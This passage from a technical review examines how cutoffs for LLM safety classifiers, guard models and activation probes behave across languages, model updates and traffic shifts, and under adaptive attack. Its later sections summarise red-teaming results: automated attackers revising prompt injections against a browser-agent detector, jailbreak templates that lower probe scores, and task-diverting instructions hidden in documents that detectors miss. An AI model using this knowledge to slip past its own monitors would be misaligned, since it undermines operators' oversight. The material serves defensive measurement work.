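| Enron emails | 17.4% | HarmBench, harmful requests, some with context | 42.8% |

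An operator can't predict these rates from the type of text alone. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the probe caught more than twice as large a share of AdvBench as of HarmBench.

Fomin also looked for the cutoff with the highest F1 on each dataset. These cutoffs ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. For all the datasets together, the best cutoff was 0.01, with an F1 of 0.848, compared with 0.793 at a cutoff of 0.5.

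These results do not show that 0.01 is a good cutoff for live traffic. About 47% of the prompts are attacks, which favours a low cutoff. At 0.5, the probe flagged 6.8% of the prompts from the five harmless datasets, and lowering the cutoff to 0.01 can only increase that share. On a service with a million exchanges a day, a 6.8% rate would produce about 68,000 false flags.

The share of prompts that are attacks also affects the best cutoff for each dataset. In BIPIA, whose best cutoff was 0.01, 95% of the prompts are attacks, so flagging everything would give an F1 of almost 98%. The deepset collection is more informative because only 37% of its prompts are attacks. Its best cutoff was also 0.01, and lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.01 improved F1 by 8 points, which is only possible if some of its attacks scored between those two values.

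Fomin trained a new probe for each held-out dataset, so the range from 0.01 to 0.73 reflects slight differences between probes as well as differences between texts, not the drift of a single guardrail. The range still shows that a cutoff chosen on familiar datasets can be far from the best one for a new dataset.

Here too, lowering the false positive rate reduces detection of some attacks much more than others. When Fomin moved the cutoff to reduce false positives from 3% to 0.4%, detection fell from 63.9% to 45.8% for direct harmful requests and from 54.1% to 11.5% for password extraction.

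### Other languages and cultures

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested guardrails in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Native speakers checked the translations and wrote new prompts about local customs, taboos and politics. Two guard models, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, had their highest F1 at a cutoff of about 0.1. At 0.5, they missed harmful texts that a lower cutoff would have caught.

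Almost half the prompts are harmful, which favours low cutoffs but can't fully explain a cutoff of 0.1. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 of about 64%, so the best F1 must be at least that high. For calibrated scores, the best cutoff is half the best F1, so it would be at least 0.32. The two models evidently give many harmful texts scores that are too low to be true probabilities.

Moving the cutoff made little difference for Gemma 3 27B, a general language model asked to classify the texts, so few of its scores can lie between the cutoffs tested. Gemma tended to flag too much, and an operator could not correct this by raising the cutoff slightly. None of the three models consistently gave middling scores to texts labeled "sensitive" in the benchmark, such as those on which annotators could not agree. The models often scored these texts as clearly safe or clearly harmful.

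Most guardrails also ranked texts less well outside English. On translated general prompts, the average area under the precision-recall curve was 5.7 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English. OpenAI's moderation service dropped from 88.0% to 78.3%, and Microsoft's from 80.0% to 74.5%. Results were lowest in Tamil and Burmese.

Tasawong and colleagues report a much larger drop in the area under the precision-recall curve, of about 36 points, on requests to write content that breaks local norms. The drop was almost the same in English as in the other languages, so translating prompts into English would probably not solve the problem. But it is partly due to the share of harmful prompts, which is about 58% for the general prompts and 22% for the requests about local norms. Random scores would give an area about equal to that share, so their area would also drop by about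 36 points. These figures alone therefore can't show how much harder the requests about local norms are.

A fixed cutoff can also make different kinds of errors in different languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages, using hateful statements without slurs or insults and harmless texts that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote and criticise it. All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour, but they tested none of its products.

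One toxicity classifier typically gave harmless texts a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a cutoff of 0.5, it missed 54% of hateful statements and flagged 42% of harmless texts in French, compared with 25% and 58% in Portuguese. The harmless texts were deliberately difficult, so the classifier would wrongly flag a smaller share of ordinary messages.

A lower cutoff for French would catch more hateful texts, but it would also flag many more harmless ones. The classifier's AUROC on French texts is 0.53, barely better than chance. At a cutoff of 0.5, it already flags 46% of hateful texts and 42% of harmless ones.

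The guard model Qwen3Guard 8B has a different problem. These are its results when only the verdict "Unsafe" counts as a flag:

| Language | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful statements caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 91.4% | 0.84 |
| Portuguese | 25.6% | 87.7% | 0.82 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 36.6% | 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 22.9% | 0.54 |

If a report gave only false positives, Hindi would look like the language the model handles best. Native speakers classified the Arabic texts with a balanced accuracy of 86%, so the texts are clear enough to classify. But Qwen3Guard's developers built it to judge requests to chatbots, and it may do better at that.

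### Local samples and separate cutoffs

The simplest remedy is to set the cutoff on harmless texts from the guardrail's own traffic. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, cutoffs set on ToxicChat worked better on WildChat than cutoffs set on Dolly did, and cutoffs set on WildChat also beat Dolly's on ToxicChat. The match was still not exact, so a sample from one chatbot is only a rough guide to the cutoff for another.

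To remove harmful texts from the sample, people need to read at least the highest-scoring ones. An operator who filters the sample with the classifier instead will throw out the false positives they want to count. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, assembled a mixture of presumably harmless prompts and discarded those that scored above 0.5, which removed 62% of the creative-writing prompts. Leong used the sample to test alarms for changing traffic, not to set a cutoff.

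If scores differ between languages or products, an operator can set a separate cutoff for each. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) lists a different cutoff for each input language, including one that keeps false positives at or below 1%. Cutoffs by product are easier to run because the operator knows whether a prompt came from the coding assistant or the email tool. Cutoffs by language require software to recognise the language, which is harder to do when people mix languages or write Hindi in Latin letters. People trying to evade the guardrail can also choose the language with the weakest protection.

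Every extra cutoff needs its own sample. If a cutoff is set to flag 1% of a sample of 500 harmless prompts in one language, its actual false positive rate in that language could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%. The operator also needs harmful texts in each language to check how well the cutoff detects them. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that, if the usual error rate is 10%, an 80% chance of detecting that one language's error rate is 10 percentage points higher requires about 200 test texts per language, and detecting a 5-point difference requires about 800.

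Small samples can also make equal error rates look different. If a guardrail has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and the operator tests 100 texts in each, the highest and lowest measured error rates will differ by 9.2 percentage points on average. An operator who changed the cutoff for the language with the highest measured rate would be reacting to chance.

Separate cutoffs can equalise false positive rates across languages, but they can't correct a classifier's poor ranking of texts. For Arabic, users of Qwen3Guard would need a better classifier or human reviewers who know the language. Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to such reviewers.

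### Why a steady flag rate can hide missed attacks

Operators can watch the flag rate continuously without labelling any texts. This helps them notice changes in harmless text, because nearly all traffic is harmless. In the example at the start of this section, a rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 3% almost triples the flag rate.

The flag rate is a poor guide to detection for the same reason. When the guardrail goes from catching 90% of harmful exchanges to catching 45%, daily flags fall only from 10,890 to 10,440. A rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 1.045% would offset that drop and leave the flag rate unchanged. If the guardrail caught nothing harmful, it would still flag 1.00% of traffic, compared with 1.09% when it caught 90% of harmful exchanges.

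Monitoring the whole distribution of scores gives more information. Leong compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This is the largest difference between the two samples in the share of scores at or below any given value. If 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are below 0.2, the statistic is at least 0.3.

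In 91.5% of 800 test runs, the monitor raised its first alarm after the change rather than before it. With a window of 100, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average in the runs that passed Leong's checks for false alarms. But the change was drastic, from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. When only part of the traffic changed, that part had to make up about 20% of the total for the monitor to detect it at least 80% of the time. In a simulation, a method called CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a share of 4% after about 930 prompts. Both shares are far above the 0.1% of harmful traffic in the example, so a new kind of attack could go undetected.

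Such monitors can also raise false alarms. Leong's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when harmless prompts came from several sources, including code and creative writing, and fell to 2.6% after recalibration on a representative sample. An alarm shows that the scores have changed, but someone still has to label texts to find out whether the error rates have changed.

When harm is rare, an operator can learn little about detection from a random sample of labelled texts. If the operator checks 1,000 unflagged exchanges from the example service, there is a 90% chance that none of them is harmful. Even if the guardrail had stopped catching anything, there would still be a 36% chance of finding no harmful exchanges. To collect 100 harmful exchanges at random, the operator would have to label about 100,000.

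Reviewing only texts that score just below the cutoff finds some missed attacks with less labeling, but it doesn't find attacks with very low scores. Operators can also keep a separate collection of attacks, add new types as they appear, and regularly test the guardrail on it without changing the cutoff. This directly measures how many attacks the guardrail catches, but only for the types in the collection.

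Labels made by a model can reduce the amount of human labelling needed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines them with a few human labels to raise an alarm when a model's error rate increases. In a question-answering test, the method shortened the time to an alarm and kept false alarms below the 15% target. It is harder to apply to a guardrail if the labelling model misses the same attacks as the guardrail, because the few human labels may include hardly any harmful texts to correct those errors.

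*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) used labelled audits to repair safety classifiers after their traffic had changed. With 300 labels per attempt and up to four attempts, the method repaired 79 of 100 cases, 64 of them on the first attempt. A repair counted as successful if it stayed within a tolerance of 5 percentage points. The measured detection rates had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, so an operator who sees detection fall from 90% to 85% in an audit of that size can't tell whether the guardrail has become worse.

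## Rechecking the cutoff after a model update

A guardrail's error rates can change even if users keep sending the same kinds of text, because a model update can change the scores while the threshold stays the same. A probe reads the activations of the model it guards, so the same prompt can get a different score when that model is updated. A provider can also update the classifier behind a scoring service, as OpenAI warns its customers it may do.

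### How a shift in scores changes the error rates

Suppose that the scores of harmless texts follow a normal distribution, and measure them in standard deviations from their mean. A cutoff that flags 1% of harmless texts is then at 2.33. Harmful texts have the same spread, but score 3 standard deviations higher on average. An update then moves every score by one standard deviation:

| | Before the update | All scores higher | All scores lower |
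|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts flagged | 1.0% | 9.2% | 0.04% |
| Harmful texts caught | 75% | 95% | 37% |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

AUROC stays the same because the order of the texts hasn't changed. In the service with a million exchanges a day, the upward shift would raise false flags from about 10,000 to 92,000, and users would soon complain. The downward shift is harder to notice, since complaints would almost stop while the guardrail missed most attacks.

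A change in spread has a similar effect. If the mean stays the same but the standard deviation of the harmless scores grows by a quarter, the old cutoff is 1.86 new standard deviations above the mean and flags 3.1% of harmless texts.

### Frozen probes on 16 model updates

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured these shifts on 16 updates of public language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the new model, using the same prompts. They tested two of the updates on two datasets each and the other 14 on one, which makes 18 test cells.

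A threshold "fails closed" if its false positive rate at least doubles, and "fails open" if the rate falls to half or less. To reduce the influence of chance, Shire and Kim trained five versions of each probe. They also split the harmless prompts 1,000 times into one part for setting the threshold and another for testing it, and averaged the results.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Six from a base model to its chat version, one between two base models | Four new releases of chat models, five steps in training a chat model |
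| Failed closed | 8 of 9 cells | 2 of 9 |
| Failed open | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 6 |

The largest rise came when the base model Mistral 7B gave way to its chat version. The false positive rate went from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. No other cell had a larger change in AUROC in either direction. These are five of the 18 cells:

| Update | False positive rate, new ÷ old | Detection rate | AUROC |
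|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo 2, base to first chat training | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, base models | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo 2, last step of chat training | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The ratios are averages over the 1,000 divisions, so the first is not exactly 15.12 divided by 1.01. The detection rate rose along with the false positive rate in all ten cells that failed closed, and fell by half in the one that failed open.

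The results show that a threshold can fail badly while AUROC barely changes, but they don't show how often this happens. Shire and Kim picked the Phase 1 updates without a fixed rule, and four of the ten cells that failed closed are so close to the twofold limit that splitting the prompts differently could move them across it.

The difference between the phases is also hard to interpret. The models received bare prompts in Phase 1, but in Phase 2 all but one received them in the chat format their developers intended. Both updates that failed closed in Phase 2 also changed the text around the prompt. When Shire and Kim used activations from the last input position instead of an average over the user's message, and reselected the layer and probe, no Phase 2 cell failed closed. Two of the cells with a changed format failed open instead.

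At the looser 5% target, five of the 18 cells failed closed and one failed open. Another five cells, which had been close to the limit, failed at the 1% target but not at 5%. Their false positive rates after the update were 2.1 to 3.2 times as high as before at the 1% target, and 1.6 to 1.8 times as high at 5%.

Training meant to make a model safer can cause a fixed threshold to flag many more harmless prompts. Shire and Kim trained copies of Mistral 7B on general instructions or on safety data. After 25 steps on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the false positive rate reached 21 times its target at the worst layer, compared with 1.6 times after the same number of steps on general instructions. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards what the probe treats as harmful. They did only one training run per dataset, so another run could give different figures.

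### What Shire and Kim predicted in advance

The failure counts, the rise to 15.12% and the AUROC changes are descriptive results. Shire and Kim chose the twofold limits after seeing the first Phase 1 scores and classified the 18 cells after they had all the scores.

Before they had any Phase 2 test scores, they registered the rule for choosing the Phase 2 updates and a prediction that changes in the mean and spread of the harmless scores would explain most changes in the false positive rate. The prediction held. The change in the rate calculated from the mean and spread was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90.5% of 63 combinations of update and layer, compared with 73.0% when they used the mean alone. For the 22 combinations in which the rate had clearly moved, a group they selected afterwards, the shares were 77.3% and 40.9%.

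They also correctly predicted that training on PKU-SafeRLHF would do more damage than training on general instructions. They expected the damage to grow with more training, but it was greatest after only 25 steps.

"Registered" here means recorded in a dated entry in the researchers' own private repository, which offers less protection than a public registry. They do report their failures, however. Of 107 predictions, 69 held, 32 were wrong or unsupported, and six had no clear outcome or were withdrawn. For most of the 24 that they list as failed, the predicted effect was larger than the data showed.

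### Which checks detect a failed threshold

An operator could check a probe after an update by measuring its AUROC again. Duan (2026) did this in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* for 2,520 combinations of model, monitoring task, update, layer and probe. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a "big drop" and considered a probe no longer usable if its AUROC was below 0.70.

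Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs less computing power, caused a big drop in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small dataset, caused a big drop in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes for private information were the most fragile, with big drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes for refusal. Duan recommends checking probes after any fine-tuning and at least spot-checking them after quantization.

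These criteria can identify a probe that no longer ranks texts well, but none of Shire and Kim's 18 cells counted as stale under them. Shire and Kim used 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from Phase 1 to compare the criteria with three checks that need only an operator's stored harmless prompts. The false positive rate had changed by at least a factor of two in about 103 of the combinations.

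| Check | Failed thresholds detected | Sound thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|
| Duan's AUROC criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Test for any shift in harmless scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Estimated false positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of flagged harmless prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The shift test uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which Leong applied to live traffic. It raises many false alarms because it reacts to changes anywhere on the score scale. If an update moves scores from 0.1 to 0.2, the test may raise an alarm even though a threshold of 0.8 still flags the same prompts.

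The estimate uses the mean μ and standard deviation s of the stored prompts' scores to calculate the share above the threshold T:

estimated false positive rate = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / s)

Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. The operator calculates the rate from the old model's scores and again from the new model's, and the check raises an alarm if the rate has at least doubled or halved. In the example at the start of this section, the two estimates are 1.0% and 9.2%.

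The direct count does about as well as the estimate and doesn't assume a normal distribution, so it is the natural first choice. However, a 1% threshold flags only about ten of 1,000 stored prompts, so a few more or fewer can change the result. The estimate uses all 1,000 scores, but it can be wrong if the highest scores don't follow the normal curve.

Neither method measures detection. To measure it, the operator also has to run a stored set of labelled attacks through the new model, which takes computing time but no new labels.

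### Resetting the threshold

If the false positive rate has changed, the operator can reset the threshold using the same stored prompts. The new model processes each prompt, the probe scores it, and the operator sets the cutoff at the score that flags 1% of the prompts. The operator needs the prompts themselves because their old scores can't be used to set a cutoff for the new model. In the example where every score rises by one standard deviation, the cutoff moves from 2.33 to 3.33, and both error rates return to their old values.

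In the nine Phase 1 cells, resetting the threshold brought the average false positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, but it didn't always restore detection. For the Mistral update with the largest rise, detection was 39.6% before the update, 79.1% with the old threshold and 35.1% after the reset. The apparent improvement with the old threshold came from flagging far more prompts of both kinds.

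A single reset is less exact than these averages, because only about ten of the 1,000 prompts determine the cutoff. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for the number of harmless texts needed:

n ≈ 4 / (r² × p)

Here p is the target rate and r is the acceptable relative error. Estimating a rate of 1% to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400 texts.

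The stored prompts must also resemble the harmless prompts that users send now. According to Shire and Kim, *The Base Case*, an anonymous 2026 submission, found that a reset restored the false positive rate only when the prompts came from the same population as the original sample. The sample must also be secure, because Shire and Kim found that someone who tampers with it can make the guardrail miss nearly all harmful prompts after a reset.

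Duan proposes a different repair, which converts the new model's activations into approximately what the old model would have produced. It needs no labels, and it repaired all 111 stale probes in Duan's test, as judged by AUROC. Shire and Kim tried two versions on 27 updated and fine-tuned models. The false positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 on all 27 models with one version and on 13 with the other. An operator who uses this repair still has to measure the false positive rate and may have to reset the threshold.

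A provider with many customers could save them from having to reset their cutoffs after each update. Berlin, who works at Cisco, converts raw scores to a scale on which 0.3 always means a false positive rate of 1%, 0.5 means 0.1% and 0.7 means 0.01%. The provider refits the conversion on harmless texts at every release, so a customer who blocks at 0.5 can keep that setting.

Berlin tested the conversion with a fraud detector on card transactions. The 0.1% setting flagged 0.1005% of 139,315 legitimate transactions that were not used in the fitting. But all the transactions came from one dataset and the detector never changed, so the test doesn't show how well the scale holds across real updates or on chatbot prompts.

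### The Perspective API

Many people have relied on the Perspective API, though its scores have no such fixed meaning. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched this free service for scoring toxic comments in 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that it processed 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers including the New York Times used it. They found 241 papers that use or study the service. Some researchers used it to measure online debate, and others used it to remove toxic text from training data or grade the output of language models.

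Most of these uses need a cutoff. Coral, whose Talk software runs comment sections for news organisations, set its default at 0.8. Many researchers used 0.5, and some used 0.7 or didn't report their choice. Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change, and users couldn't stay on an old version.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence beginnings used to test whether language models produce toxic text. In 2020, 21,744 of these prompts scored above 0.5. When the researchers rescored them in February 2023, only 11,676 did. They report a 49% drop, but their counts give 46%.

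Some of the changes were clearly improvements. The score for the beginning of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Scores for several prompts with unusual compound swear words rose from below 0.25 to above 0.5. Even a better classifier can make a fixed cutoff unsuitable, because the operator chose that cutoff for the old classifier's errors.

The drop would probably be smaller on ordinary comments. RealToxicityPrompts used the old scores to select equal numbers of sentences from four score ranges. High-scoring sentences are rare on the web, so this selection included unusually many texts that the old model had wrongly scored as toxic. Almost any later model would have given many of them lower scores.

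The updates also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, had scored the output of 37 models at different times. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the same texts in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place even though its share of toxic output fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, because many models had similar results.

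For the same reason, new methods could look better than they were. Researchers often scored a new method's output themselves but copied older methods' scores from earlier papers, and later versions of the service tended to give lower scores. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all published output before comparing it. For a benchmark that keeps adding models, they recommend scoring a fixed set of texts each time and rescoring everything if the results for that set change. An operator can rescore stored prompts in the same way to detect an unannounced update.

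Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will close after December 31, 2026, because there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind. Nobody will then be able to check an old result by rescoring the texts, or add a new model to a benchmark on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will be able to compare a replacement with Perspective on those texts, but not on new ones.

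A website that blocks comments at a Perspective score of 0.8 can't just keep that cutoff when it switches to another classifier. While Perspective is still running, the site can score a sample of harmless comments with both services, count how many Perspective flags at 0.8, and choose the cutoff at which the replacement flags the same share. The two services will still flag some different comments, so the site also needs to compare how many of the comments its moderators have removed each service catches. Jigsaw doesn't directly help sites switch, and a site that waits until January will have to rely on the Perspective scores it has saved.

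## Testing the cutoff against deliberate evasion

A guardrail's miss rate can rise even if the classifier, the guarded model and the cutoff all stay the same, because attackers choose what they send. A measured miss rate is an average over one collection of attacks. It predicts the miss rate in use only if new attacks resemble that collection, and attackers have an incentive to look for ones that don't.

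Suppose a guardrail misses 50 of 1,000 test attacks, or 5%. Someone who finds a text that the guardrail misses can reuse it and share it. If half of all harmful exchanges use such a text and the other half resemble the test attacks, the guardrail misses 52.5% of them. The false positive rate is less affected, because harmless users rarely try to trigger a guardrail.

### Repeated tries

An attacker who fails can also try again. If the guardrail misses each attempt with probability m, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

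1 − (1 − m)^n

| Miss rate | 1 try | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

Real attempts are not independent. Some goals may be hard to reach however often the attacker tries, which helps the defender. Suppose a guardrail misses 10% of attempts at half of all harmful goals and none at the other half. Its average miss rate is 5%, but 20 attempts at a randomly chosen goal have a 44% chance of at least one success, compared with 64% if every attempt had an independent 5% chance. Attackers may also learn from failures what the guardrail blocks, which gives later attempts a better chance than the first.

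*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI search company Perplexity and two universities, reports a test of a small detector placed in front of a browser agent, an AI model that reads web pages and acts for a user. With its cutoff fixed in advance, the detector blocked 94.53% of pages with prompt injections in their original form and 6.93% of clean pages. An automated attacker then revised each injection after seeing how the agent responded, with up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks.

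| Attack success | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Average number of attempts | 9.73 | 16.98 |

In the averages, a task on which the attacker never succeeded counts as 64 attempts. With the detector in place, if attempts had been independent and each had kept the initial success rate of 1.37%, the attacker would have succeeded on about 10% of the tasks within eight attempts. It succeeded on 60%, so feedback made a large difference. From the second attempt to the eighth, each new attempt succeeded on about 12% of the remaining tasks. That share fell to about 3% for the next eight attempts and 1.4% after that, probably because the attacker had already succeeded on the easier tasks.

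Of the 862 successful attacks, 848 used a page that the detector had let through. In the other 14, the detector blocked the page but the attacker still reached the goal, for example because the goal was to disrupt the user's task.

The cutoff was also low for a product. With the detector in place, the agent completed 91.21% of its legitimate tasks on clean pages, down from 97.85%. Chen and colleagues also report results for a higher cutoff, which had a false positive rate of 0.88% on pages in the same format. The detection rate at that cutoff, calculated from its F1 score, is about 84% for unmodified injections, compared with 94% at the lower one. The higher cutoff would have let more attacks through, though they report no adaptive test of it.

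### Other tests with adaptive attackers

Replaying recorded attacks is easier than running new ones, but it tests less. The security company Gray Swan had used an automated attacker against Beam, the language model that the Iris probe guards. Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks with the probe on and its cutoff set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. The share of all attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%.

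The probe was less effective when measured by behaviour than by attempt. The attacker tried to produce 88 harmful behaviours and succeeded at least once on 77 of them before monitoring. For 16 of those, at least one success still went unflagged by the probe. The probe therefore caught 93% of successful attempts, but it caught every success for only 79% of the behaviours the attacker had produced. The second figure matters more if one success is enough to do the damage. The attacker also received no feedback from the probe, so the replay doesn't measure what an attacker that adapted to the probe would have achieved.

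The same cutoff flagged about 0.6% of harmless sessions in a separate collection of coding work, compared with 5% of those in the validation set. The validation sessions were deliberately difficult, so the cutoff disrupts ordinary programmers less than the 5% figure suggests.

Other adaptive tests have given very different results. In a preliminary test in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), one detector caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, but none after an attacker who knew part of its design adapted them. *AlignSentinel* (2026) reports false positive and miss rates for a prompt-injection detector before and after an adaptive attack, and found only a slight rise in misses. A small rise can mean that the detector is robust or that the attacker was weak. To interpret it, an operator needs to know how many attempts the attacker had, what feedback the attacker received and how many harmless texts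 the detector flagged at the same cutoff.

In their work on probes for Gemini, Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, although they do improve detection on several other kinds of unfamiliar text.

### Missed attacks with scores near zero

Lowering the cutoff works well for catching missed attacks that scored just below it, but Biswas (2026) found in *Confidently Wrong* that missed attacks often score far lower.

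Biswas tested three public prompt-injection detectors: one from the company Protect AI, and two versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Each cutoff was the score that flagged 1% of 399 harmless prompts, so only about four prompts determined it. The cutoffs were 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021. Biswas then applied them unchanged to five sets of texts, including attacks from the original source. Each cell below gives the share of attacks missed, followed by the share of harmless texts flagged.

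| Texts | Protect AI | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections, from the source of the cutoff | 54.8% / 1.0% | 53.2% / 1.0% | 83.7% / 1.0% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 13.6% / 1.3% | 1.0% / 16.6% | 8.3% / 19.6% |
| Documents with an instruction to add harmful content | 65.0% / 39.7% | 21.7% / 14.5% | 90.0% / 2.7% |
| Documents with an instruction that diverts the model's task | 69.3% / 39.7% | 69.3% / 14.5% | 96.7% / 2.7% |
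| Harmless prompts with typical injection words | no attacks / 46.0% | no attacks / 19.2% | no attacks / 13.0% |

The miss rate ranged from 1% to 97% even though no cutoff changed. The detectors did best on jailbreak prompts, which resemble what their developers built them to catch, and worst on instructions that divert a model without containing anything harmful. Further experiments suggested that the detectors react mainly to what an instruction says, not to whether someone has planted it in a document.

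Biswas also averaged 1 − score over the missed attacks to measure how confidently the detectors had classed them as safe. Biswas calls this average "severity", but it doesn't measure how much harm an attack does. The average was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with at least ten misses, so software that reads the scores as probabilities would treat the missed attacks as almost certainly safe.

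The low cutoffs partly guarantee this result. An attack that the larger Prompt-Guard-2 misses must score below 0.004, so the confidence on misses can't be lower than 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and notes that the missed attacks scored, on average, 2 to 30 times lower than the cutoffs. But 99% of the harmless prompts also scored below 0.004 on this detector, so a score of 0.002 is ordinary and doesn't indicate unusually strong evidence of safety.

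### Why overall calibration error can hide the misses

The larger Prompt-Guard-2 had an expected calibration error of 0.062 on the documents with harmful instructions, but 0.907 on the attacks alone. Biswas argues that the first figure hides the danger because most of the texts are harmless and the detector correctly gives them low scores.

The test contained 60 attacks among 838 texts, or 7.2%. If the detector had given every attack a score of 0, the attacks would have added at most 0.072 to the overall error. This limit shrinks as attacks become rarer. In the example service with 1,000 harmful exchanges among a million, giving all of them a score of 0 would add at most 0.001.

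The error of 0.907 can also be misleading. The correct answer for every attack is 1, so the error on attacks alone is 1 minus their average score of 0.093. Even the perfectly calibrated classifier from the earlier example, which scores every exchange 0.001, would have an error of 0.999 on the attacks.

The detector caught 78.3% of these 60 attacks, its best result on instructions hidden in documents, because its cutoff of 0.004 was so low that most of them scored above it. Operators therefore can't infer the miss rate from either calibration figure and have to count misses at the cutoff they use.

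### When a lower cutoff helps

Lowering a cutoff from 0.5 to 0.3 catches the attacks that score between those two values, but not those that score 0.002. To catch those, the operator has to lower the cutoff into the range where most harmless texts score.

At its cutoff of 0.028, the Protect AI detector flagged 39.7% of harmless documents but caught only 30.7% of the instructions that divert a model from its task. Its AUROC on these texts was 0.42, worse than random scoring. Lowering the cutoff to catch more attacks would flag even more harmless documents.

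Biswas also reset each cutoff to flag 1% of the harmless documents. This raised the cutoffs, because the documents scored higher than the original prompts, and the detectors then missed 96% to 100% of the diverting instructions. The frozen cutoffs had caught more of these instructions only because they were low enough to flag more than 1% of the harmless documents.

For a fourth detector, Biswas asked a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whether each text contained an injection, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. At its frozen cutoff, the model missed 80.5% of the diverting instructions. But its AUROC was 0.91, and it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, so an operator willing to flag 1% of them could lower the cutoff and catch more attacks.

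### Blocking attacks that would have failed

Many attacks would fail even without a guardrail because the model refuses or doesn't follow them. A detection rate counts these together with the attacks that would have worked. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), for instance, multiplies the success rate by the miss rate to estimate the share of attacks that both succeed and escape detection. This estimate is correct only if the guardrail misses successful and failed attacks equally often.

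In Biswas's tests, attacks that the two larger detectors missed were about as likely to work as those they caught. Biswas ran the document injections on two small language models with no other defence, and 41% worked on one model and 43% on the other. Between 38% and 44% of the attacks these detectors missed worked, compared with 37% to 46% of those they caught. The detectors missed 53% to 68% of the attacks that worked.

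Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, found a much worse result for scores based on a model's internal signals. They trained a score to recognise harmful prompts from the attention patterns of Llama 3.1 8B, which show how strongly the model draws on different parts of its input. They then put each of 100 harmful requests into one of five standard jailbreak templates. The templates raised the share of requests that the model answered harmfully from 5% to 27%, but the prompts scored as less harmful than they had without the templates.

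The researchers set the cutoff on harmless prompts at two nominal false positive rates:

| Nominal false positive rate | Rate on similar harmless prompts | Failed attacks blocked | Successful attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7% | 42.5% (31 of 73) | 14.8% (4 of 27) |
| 10% | 11.1% | 80.8% (59 of 73) | 29.6% (8 of 27) |

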